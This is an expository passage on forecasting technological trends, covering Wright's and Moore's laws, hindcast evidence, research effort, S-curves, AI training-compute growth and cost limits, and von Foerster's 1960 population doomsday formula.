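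Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's law and exponential growth in production together imply Wright's law. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(rt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −a/r. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts, which explains their near-tie.

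Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, recast Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, as a random walk and tested it on 51 technologies. Their hindcasts used the actual later production figures, a considerable advantage over a real forecast, yet Wright's law did only slightly better than a time trend. Cumulative production smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. They calculate that if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of production's own growth rate. Knowing cumulative production then adds little to knowing the date. For solar modules, the two methods gave an almost identical drift of about −12% a year.

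The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters when someone plans to change production. If a government subsidises solar panels so that output grows faster, Wright's law implies that costs will fall faster too, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate. Data from steadily growing industries cannot show which law is right. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and cost does not prove that higher production causes costs to fall.

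Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested such formulas and expert judgment by checking forecasts starting from various past years against costs in 2019. The six technologies, as CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them, were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell (devices that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen). The experts had answered structured surveys, and the statistical models based their forecasts on either time or the amount of equipment installed.

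The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally too narrow. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier reviews of expert forecasts that found the same overconfidence.

Both methods, however, produced central forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. This is plausible, and it shows a weakness in treating technologies as independent, because a common cause can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction. The sample is small, and the forecasts reached at most ten years ahead. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of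 technological change* cautions against concluding that models beat experts in general.

### Do the databases contain only successes?

All these hindcasts may be biased because people compile long cost records for products that succeeded. A product that never became cheap may have disappeared before anyone collected ten years of prices. Nagy and colleagues chose technologies by the availability of data. Lafond and colleagues took their sample from published studies of falling costs and warn that it is likely to be strongly biased.

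Farmer and Lafond added to the problem by excluding the 13 technologies that were not clearly improving. They identified these from each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. The excluded technologies include petrol, crude oil, sugar, maize and nuclear electricity. One in five technologies showed no significant fall in cost, even though someone had thought each of them worth tracking.

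Farmer and Lafond repeated their test many times on random halves of the 53 technologies and obtained similar errors. This shows that the result does not depend on a few technologies, but it does not answer the objection about selection, because every half comes from the same selected set. A better answer is that most of the set is fairly ordinary. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, many of which improved by only a few per cent a year, and the hindcasts include records in which the trend visibly changed. The timing of the data may still make the method look more accurate than it is. Many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, a year before the first oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials.

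The bias rules out using these data to estimate how likely a new invention is to improve exponentially. It affects forecasts less for technologies that already have a long record of improvement, since most of the hindcasts are for such technologies. Even for these, the true errors are probably somewhat larger than the published ones, because the sample includes too few technologies whose progress stopped.

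### Where extrapolation has worked

The hindcasts most strongly support extrapolating the cost of something that stays the same. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a good unit because it does the same work today as it did in 1950, while a television set is a poor one because sets have improved so much. Farmer and Lafond kept some poor units in their data for lack of better ones, and think cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate.

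Under the formula, increasing the record from 5 yearly changes to 20 cuts the variance of a forecast 20 years ahead from 100K² to 40K². Without any record, a forecaster has to borrow a rate from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one way of doing this, in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much it has to change for each site. It reports that the resulting ranges largely overlapped with actual costs for wind and two kinds of solar power. *The structure of technological learning* shows that even at the same learning rate, forecasts for electrolysis equipment can differ considerably, depending on whether one assumes that experience in one region or design lowers costs in another.

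Production also grew steadily in nearly all the technologies tested, so the hindcasts provide little evidence about what happens when it stalls. Forecasting production is harder, and Lafond's group has since taken it up. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews the group's decade of work on cost trends and sets out what remains to be done. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast the spread of technologies with curves that eventually level off. For 2050, 24 years ahead, their 90% range for the world's solar output is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), a 16-fold spread.

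Evidence is scarce for forecasts more than 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond extended their test to 73 years and found much the same pattern, but only six of their technologies have long enough records. By their counting rule, nearly four in five of these longer forecasts are for American milk. Transistors and computer memory are the only computing technologies among the six, so the 30-year forecasts common in arguments about machines overtaking people have had very little direct testing.

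## What keeps a technology improving exponentially

Few forecasts longer than 20 years have been checked, so a forecaster who extends a trend that far also needs to know what drives it and whether that driver will last. Four explanations recur in the literature: producers learn by producing, companies put more people on research, new technologies replace those that have reached their limits, and an industry agrees on a timetable.

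### Learning by producing

Wright's law takes its name from the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who reported the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. Its formula is

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b),

where a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how fast cost falls. Doubling cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b). Each doubling therefore cuts cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. Lafond and colleagues estimate b at 0.85 for transistors and 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cut their costs by about 44% and 23%. The economist Matt Clancy offers an intuitive reason. A young technology has many features that nobody has yet tried to improve, so experiments made alongside production often pay off.

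Time does not appear in Wright's law. It enters through the growth of output:

1. Suppose annual output grows by a fixed percentage. Cumulative output soon grows by the same percentage. If a factory makes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in successive years, the running totals are 1, 3, 7 and 15, which also come close to doubling. Cumulative output is then X₀e^(rt), where X₀ is the starting total and r the growth rate.
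2. Put this into Wright's law: cost = a × (X₀e^(rt))^(−b).
3. Separate the part that changes with time: cost = aX₀^(−b) × e^(−brt).
4. The first factor is simply the cost at the start, C₀, so cost = C₀e^(−brt).

Cost therefore falls exponentially with time, as in the generalised Moore's law. This reverses Sahal's derivation, which started from Moore's law. If cumulative output doubles every D years, cost halves every D/b years. The cumulative output of transistors doubled about every 14 months, so with b = 0.85 their cost should have halved about every 17 months, and it did. This match is weak evidence for Wright's law, because any two steady exponential trends, even unrelated ones, fit the formula for some value of b.

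The two laws give different forecasts once output stops growing. Suppose a product costs $100 and has a learning rate of 20%. Its annual output has doubled every year to reach 1 million, for a cumulative total of 2 million. If output keeps doubling every year, the total does too, and cost falls by 20% a year. If output instead stays at 1 million a year, the total reaches 4 million after two years, 8 million after six and 16 million after fourteen, so cost falls to $80, $64 and about $51 at those points.

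| Years later | Cost if output keeps doubling | Cost if output stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $64 | $80 |
| 6 | $26 | $64 |
| 14 | $4.40 | $51 |
| 30 | $0.12 | $41 |

If output stays flat, each 20% cut in cost takes twice as long as the one before. The cost trend, once straight on a logarithmic scale, flattens even though the learning rate has not changed. Raising output by a fixed amount each year would delay the flattening but not prevent it.

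The flattening could be more abrupt. Nagy and colleagues found that the annual-output formula's forecasts were only a little worse than those of Wright's law, and they take this as a sign that economies of scale matter as well as learning. If scale alone explained the falling cost, the product in the example would cost $100 for as long as annual output stayed at 1 million.

The effect of production on costs is hard to measure because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) addresses this problem using American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it was at war, whatever they cost. INET Oxford points out in a summary that output also rose and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time. The study attributes the fall in costs about equally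 to growing experience and to a time trend that did not depend on it. If peacetime industries are similar, a technology whose output levelled off would lose roughly half its rate of improvement. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) describes 13 technologies that improved substantially before anyone sold them, through research into new materials, new processes and smaller features.

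The effect of price on demand may also help to explain why production so often grows exponentially. Lower costs raise sales, which lowers costs further. If price follows cost and nothing else affects demand, this loop produces a steady growth rate only when a 1% price cut raises annual sales by 1/b per cent, which is about 1.2% for transistors and 2.6% for solar modules. If buyers respond less strongly, growth gradually slows unless new uses, rising incomes or subsidies make up the difference.

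### Rising research effort

Chip companies also pay people to look for improvements, and they now pay many more of them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

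They take the growth rate from Moore's law, a steady 35% a year. To estimate the number of researchers, they divide the total research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. The growth rate stayed the same, so productivity per researcher must have fallen 18-fold.

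Economists often describe this with a more general formula, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey in *Estimating Idea Production*:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the level of the technology, I is the research input, and θ is a constant. A larger β means progress gets harder faster as the technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. Growth stays steady only if the rise in I^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β), which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as I. As with Wright's law, a constant percentage gain requires an input that grows exponentially.

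If companies stopped adding researchers, the formula implies that the doubling time for transistors would rise from two years to four after about 15 years, and to six after about 30. This calculation uses the 35% and 7% growth rates above and assumes that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers do twice as much. It is only an illustration, because the data do not establish the formula. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, models that include research input, however it is measured, do not fit the record significantly better than a model in which it has no effect.

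In the most detailed criticism, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out that the result depends on defining an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* likewise asks why anyone should expect going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density to take no more people than the first doubling did. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition is a convenience, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The objection matters little here, because extrapolating a trend line depends on whether exponential growth is getting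 harder to achieve.

The head count is a more serious problem. Much of the research at companies such as Intel has nothing to do with making transistors smaller, and when Bloom and colleagues count only semiconductor research, the increase drops from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that three further assumptions could eliminate it. Half of the remaining research might concern other devices, such as solar cells and sensors. The average researcher might be a quarter as productive because the most gifted engineers left for software, and ageing companies might have become half as efficient. Each doubling would then take half as many comparable researchers as in 1971. Dividing research spending by wages should correct for talent, but only if pay reflects ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned only about 1.2 times the average salary of a male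 graduate in 1976.

Guzey and colleagues think their own scenario, in which the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant, is extremely unlikely. In reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the world had as many researchers of equal quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. The blog Nintil tried to overturn the result using the same data. It excluded Intel, by far the largest spender, on the suspicion that Intel had distorted the result, and counted only the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers. Research input, adjusted for wages, still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015. The increase was clearly large, though the exact multiple is doubtful.

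Evidence from the wider economy is more mixed. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms for 45 years and found that they now obtain more patents per unit of research, but that their growth, after allowing for their patents, has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since changes in the law can alter how often companies file for them, and the study does not single out chips.

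### A run of S-curves

In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Nicholas Bloom said it was obvious that individual fields slow down, and that the question was whether enough new ones appear to compensate. A single technology often follows a logistic curve,

K / (1 + e^(−r(t−τ))),

which starts out nearly exponential, reaches half its ceiling K at time τ, and then levels off. Now add a series of such curves, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last and a midpoint 6.6 years later. The total rises tenfold every 6.6 years, which is a doubling every two years, and on a logarithmic scale the separate steps blur into something close to a straight line. The slope depends on how soon each successor arrives and how much better it is. If successors came every 13 years instead, the doubling time would be four years.

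*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) looked for such steps in the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold each year from 1959 to 2013. It measured transistors per square millimetre, because chips can also gain transistors by getting bigger. An exponential with one change of rate, from a 17-month doubling time to 33 months, fitted poorly and fell below every data point after 1999. Six S-curves fitted much better. Each curve describes a wave in which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, including the silicon gate around 1971 and the use of deep-ultraviolet lasers to print circuits in the 1990s.

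We can be more confident that improvement was uneven than that it came in a particular number of waves. Burg and Ausubel penalised their models for extra parameters, but the algorithm they used to find the waves looked for steep rises followed by plateaus. Two long S-curves also fitted better than the exponential. Some plateaus may reflect a company earning back its investment in a factory rather than engineers running out of ideas.

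The largest recent change of method concerned heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described a way to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Cutting a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30% halves its area and power use and makes it switch about 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors then fit on the same chip, and the power per square centimetre stays constant. This method stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking too much current.

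Chip companies responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be split among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster. Companies also used specialised chips such as GPUs, where, as Dally's breakdown showed, most of the gain came from shorter number formats and more complex instructions. Unlike smaller transistors, which had sped up almost all software, extra cores and specialised chips sped up only some of it. A performance trend that runs straight through all three stages therefore does so partly because people changed what they measured.

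Kurzweil bases a general forecast on such successions. He counts five paradigms in computing (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits) and argues that when one approaches its limits, the pressure to find another grows, so price-performance keeps rising exponentially. A long stall in price-performance despite strong demand and heavy research spending would count against this, but the argument sets no deadline for the next paradigm, so a supporter can treat any stall as a wait for it. A fair test would specify in advance what to measure and the longest acceptable pause. Since pauses of three years or so look normal in Burg and Ausubel's data, ten years without improvement would be strong evidence against Kurzweil's forecast.

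Computer memory is a possible counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. Its doubling time has lengthened to about a decade, and no replacement has restored the old pace, though Kurzweil could answer that computing as a whole kept improving. Air travel is a clearer counterexample. Jets replaced propellers, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003 without a successor. Kurzweil limits his claim to information technology, which excludes aircraft but also leaves little evidence. His five paradigms provide only four changeovers, and even if each had a 50% chance of failing, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. The evidence is weaker still because he chose computing knowing that it had kept improving.

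Some new paradigms appeared before the old ones were exhausted. Engineers invented the integrated circuit in the late 1950s, when separate transistors were still improving quickly. Nvidia developed GPUs for video games several years before heat became the limit on ordinary processors. Pressure from an old technology's limits helps explain why companies adopt a successor, but not why one is already available when they need it.

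### The roadmap as a target

A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and test equipment, which come from many companies. A supplier that finishes two years before the others has spent its money too early, and one that finishes late delays the others. In the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began to publish a shared timetable. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade, and the timetable became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

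The roadmap covered about the next 15 years. Committees of engineers started from the historical pace, set a date for each generation of chips, and worked backwards to the line widths, materials and equipment it would need. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that suppliers and laboratories would know where to direct their research. Moore's forecast thus became a target, and *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genomics, notes that the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development cycles.

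Such planning may explain part of what Bloom and colleagues found. If companies set the date first and then hire as many people as they need to meet it, growth stays steady and research budgets rise as further improvement gets harder.

Competition set the pace along with the roadmap. In the late 1990s companies moved from a new generation every three years to one every two, ahead of the published schedule, because each wanted to beat its rivals. The roadmap also could not guarantee progress. Burg and Ausubel find that miniaturisation has slowed substantially since about 2000 and appears to have departed from the roadmap, whose last edition came out in 2016. Still, Moore's law is an unusually favourable case for extrapolation because, unlike trends without a shared timetable, it had thousands of engineers whose job was to make the forecast come true.

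Transistor counts doubled every two years while several inputs also grew exponentially. Cumulative output doubled about every 14 months, and the number of researchers about every ten years. According to Rock's law, also described in *The real cost of sequencing*, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At those rates, another 30 years of Moore's law would require about eight times as many researchers and factories about 180 times as expensive. A forecast of continued doubling therefore depends on such growth. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that the rise in research effort is unsustainable and has already contributed to the slowdown in computing power.

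*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if AI systems become as capable as human researchers, companies could expand research by adding computing power instead of people. The added research might far outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether AI research will slow down before automation can speed it up.

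## How exponential trends slow, and why early data do not show it

Companies cannot keep adding researchers, factories and customers exponentially, so the trends that depend on them eventually slow. The simplest description of this slowing is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/C),

where x is the level of the quantity, C is its ceiling, and r is its growth rate far below the ceiling. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate at level x:

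growth rate = r(1 − x/C).

Growth therefore slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used up, and for most of the climb that share is tiny.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of r | Doublings below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1/64 | 98% | 6 |
| 1/16 | 94% | 4 |
| 1/10 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 1/4 | 75% | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1 |

A forecaster who can measure the growth rate to within 10% cannot detect the slowdown until the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, a little over three doublings below it. By then the quantity may have doubled twenty times at a nearly constant rate. Averaging over a long record makes the slowdown even harder to see, because growth between a thousandth and a tenth of the ceiling averages 98% of r.

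After that the curve bends quickly. If the quantity originally doubled every two years, it takes 6.3 years to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, and another 6.3 to reach nine-tenths. Over those 12.7 years it grows ninefold, while extrapolating the original rate predicts an 81-fold gain.

### Two ceilings, one set of early data

Two hypothetical technologies start at 1 and at first double every two years. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000.

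| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 12 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 16 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 20 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 970 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

After twelve years, the first two columns differ by less than 6%. Yearly shocks of about 15%, the size that Farmer and Lafond found for solar modules, would hide a gap that small. The forecaster also has to estimate r from the same data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If the technology with the lower ceiling had an initial doubling time of 1.97 years instead of 2, the two curves would stay within 3% of each other for all twelve years, then end up almost eightfold apart.

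Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data on an S-shaped curve are sensitive to the growth rate but barely sensitive to the ceiling. After the midpoint, where absolute growth is fastest, the data become sensitive to the ceiling and barely sensitive to the growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) similarly reports that, for a simulated logistic curve, the confidence region for the ceiling was extremely wide when the data covered only the early and middle stages.

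The errors also tend to be underestimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as their constraints permit, and that noisier data strengthen this bias. It describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to estimate how uncertain the results are. Sandberg and colleagues showed the bias by refitting a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as new cases came in. The estimated midpoint stayed close to the current date until the real midpoint arrived. Forecasters made the same mistake with Covid-19. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

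All this assumes that the true curve is logistic, so that its growth rate falls linearly as the level rises, but it may not be. Sandberg and colleagues construct an S-curve that grows at its full rate until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Below that halfway point, its values do not depend on the ceiling, so even perfect measurements could not reveal where the ceiling is. Something similar can happen when a product spreads, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their purchases may be a poor guide to how many ordinary customers will follow.

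Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and found that S-curves are still popular with forecasters. People have also recently fitted them to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, used the number of scientific papers in various technical fields to compare S-curves with a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past values. The S-curves were mostly about as accurate as this simpler method. But for a minority of emerging technologies, the kind for which forecasts would be most useful, their error was roughly a hundred times larger.

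### How hardware trends slowed

The clock speed of processors, the number of cycles they run each second, stopped growing with little warning. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and at 3.8 gigahertz by the end of 2004, a doubling about every two years. Between late 2000 and late 2002, the Pentium 4 went from 1.5 to 3.06 gigahertz. A forecaster looking at the record in 2002 would have had no reason to expect a slowdown. Over the next two years, the speed rose by only about a quarter, and in October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version.

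Clock speeds fell behind their old trend because chip designers could no longer limit heat by lowering the voltage. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. If the old trend had continued, it would have run at well over 1,000 gigahertz. Clock speed looks much more like Sandberg's curve, in which growth continues at the full rate until it suddenly hits a limit, than like a logistic curve that slows gradually.

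Other trends, such as growth in hard disk density, slowed without reaching any visible ceiling. In 2007 the first one-terabyte hard disk for desktop computers stored 200 gigabytes on each of its five platters, the spinning discs that hold the data. By 2011 Seagate was fitting a terabyte on one platter, a fivefold gain in about four years. Platters did not reach three terabytes until 2024. The doubling time had risen from about two years to about eight, but density was still growing and engineers were still finding new recording methods. A logistic curve fitted to the slowdown would have implied a ceiling that may not exist.

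Growth in computing per unit of energy slowed in the same way. In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Koomey later put the doubling time since 2000 at about 2.6 years, so the slowdown had begun about a decade before the first estimate appeared. The slowdown did not show in that estimate because it averaged over six decades of data. The longer doubling time cuts the gain per decade from roughly 80-fold to about 14-fold.

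Prices can rise while the technology keeps improving. This happens with memory chips, because new factories take years to build and the market swings between shortage and glut. Prices roughly doubled from 2016 to 2018 and then fell steeply. In the second half of 2025, manufacturers shifted production to the specialised memory that AI chips use, and ordinary memory became scarce. By the end of the year some modules cost about three times their summer price, and prices kept rising in early 2026. Memory had not become harder to make, but someone measuring price-performance would have recorded several years of lost progress and could not have known how much of the loss would last.

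### The limit on spending

Money can run out before a trend reaches its physical limits. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold gain over the same period. OpenAI thought that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those available in 2018.

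OpenAI's trend soon drew objections on grounds of cost. Within two months, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth so much faster than Moore's law could not last many years. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the cost in *AI and Compute*. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, and renting that much from Google cost about $450. OpenAI's trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million.

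If the trend in training compute continued and prices stayed the same, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. Its cost would pass the yearly cost of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. Training GPT-3, the record-setting language model of 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the trend implied 20,000.

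Cheaper computing would only slightly delay the point at which the cost passes US GDP. Lohn and Musser calculated that this would happen in November 2026 instead of June if computing per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delay is short because computation equals budget multiplied by computing per dollar, so the doublings of the two add up. A 3.4-month doubling time means about 3.5 doublings of computation a year, and cheaper computing supplies only a quarter or half of one. The table assumes the four-year doubling time for computing per dollar.

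| Doubling time of training compute | Doublings a year | From cheaper computing | From larger budgets | Yearly growth in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 9.7 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.4 times |
| 20 months | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.3 times |

Four years was a reasonable assumption. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that computing per dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2020 offered 5% more 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Most of the improvement came from shorter number formats, as in Dally's breakdown.

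June 2026 has passed, and no training run has cost anything close to US GDP. Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months but kept growing very fast. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that it had doubled every six months since deep learning took off, compared with about every 20 months before that. Epoch AI covered a longer period than OpenAI and put exceptionally large models in a separate group, and either change is enough to explain the slower figure. In 2024 the institute estimated that compute for the leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. Dally's figure of a 10 million-fold rise between 2012 and 2024 also implies a doubling time of about six months. A 3.4-month doubling time would have produced a rise of more than 5 trillion-fold over those twelve years.

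The cost argument was right about the trend it was about, though it was easy to read as a prediction that AI training would soon stop growing. A six-month doubling time only postpones the problem, because budgets still have to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $30 trillion, roughly a year of US output, in eight and a half years. If budgets grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, training compute would double about every three and a half years. Epoch AI also expected the eventual doubling time to be substantially longer than the old 20 months.

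The slowdown could come sooner because, as Lohn and Musser also pointed out, AI chips are in limited supply and very large numbers of them are difficult to coordinate. The spending limit, unlike a limit on voltage, can change, because how much anyone will pay depends on what the last model earned.

### A curve that reaches infinity

An extrapolation can also fail because the curve speeds up without limit. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

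population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 the denominator approaches zero, and the population becomes infinite.

The formula comes from a small change to exponential growth. Instead of keeping the proportional growth rate constant, von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that it rises with the population, because people communicate and cooperate, and more of them can therefore improve living conditions further. If the growth rate is exactly proportional to the population N, then

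dN/dt = N²/c,

where c is a constant. It follows that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/c, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. Sixty years before the end, the next doubling takes 30 years, the one after it 15, then seven and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into sixty years. An exponential curve never does this, however fast it grows.

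The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of Friday 13 November was a joke, since that was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. World population is now about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

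For more than thirty years the formula was surprisingly good.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in Science titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

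The population growth rate had peaked long before, in 1963, at just over 2% a year, and was below 1% by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth had fallen below the required rate by the mid-1970s, but the population was by then so far above the formula's curve that it took another twenty years to fall below it. A graph of the yearly growth rate would have shown the problem while the total population still made the forecast look on track.

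This also explains why later studies give different dates for the break. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, plot the growth rate against population and find that about 12,000 years of acceleration ended abruptly in the mid-1960s. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, also examine growth rates and find that a new pattern has held for about six decades. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots 1/N and finds a nearly straight line until 2000 that would reach zero in 2030 if extended.

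The formula failed because people had fewer children. Lehman and colleagues link the timing to lower child mortality, new contraceptives, women's move into paid work, and the growing need for education to get a job. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that births could fall. They discussed heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and made their forecast conditional on growth continuing as before. But their equation had no term for a fall in births or its causes. It described population growth in a period when more people meant faster growth, and data from that period could not show when that relationship would end.

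New data did not quickly settle the matter either. Around 2000, Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, refitted the acceleration and moved the critical date to 2052, give or take ten years, although they knew that growth had already peaked. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The population already seems slightly above that peak, though his data series runs a little lower than the United Nations' figures.

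### Slowdowns forecast too early

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake with the same population data. In the 1920s and 1930s, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves to world population and predicted a series of upper limits. Lehman and colleagues recount that the population passed each one. Pearl had assumed that growth was already slowing towards a limit, but the percentage growth rate was rising.

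Oil forecasts went wrong in a similar way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, though shale drilling later raised it above that peak. The world peak did not come, and Sandberg and colleagues chart repeated later predictions that it was imminent. These forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil is finite, but that fact alone does not show when production will fall.

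Many predictions that Moore's law was about to end have been wrong. In the 1980s many engineers doubted that light could print lines much narrower than a micrometre, but chipmakers now print lines less than a thirtieth as wide. The title of a 2002 paper by Tuomi referred to the death of Moore's law. The Pentium 4, released two years earlier, had 42 million transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has 104 billion, which is a doubling about every two years. Each piece is also nearly four times as large as the Pentium 4, so density doubled about every two and a half years, which is slower than before but still exponential.

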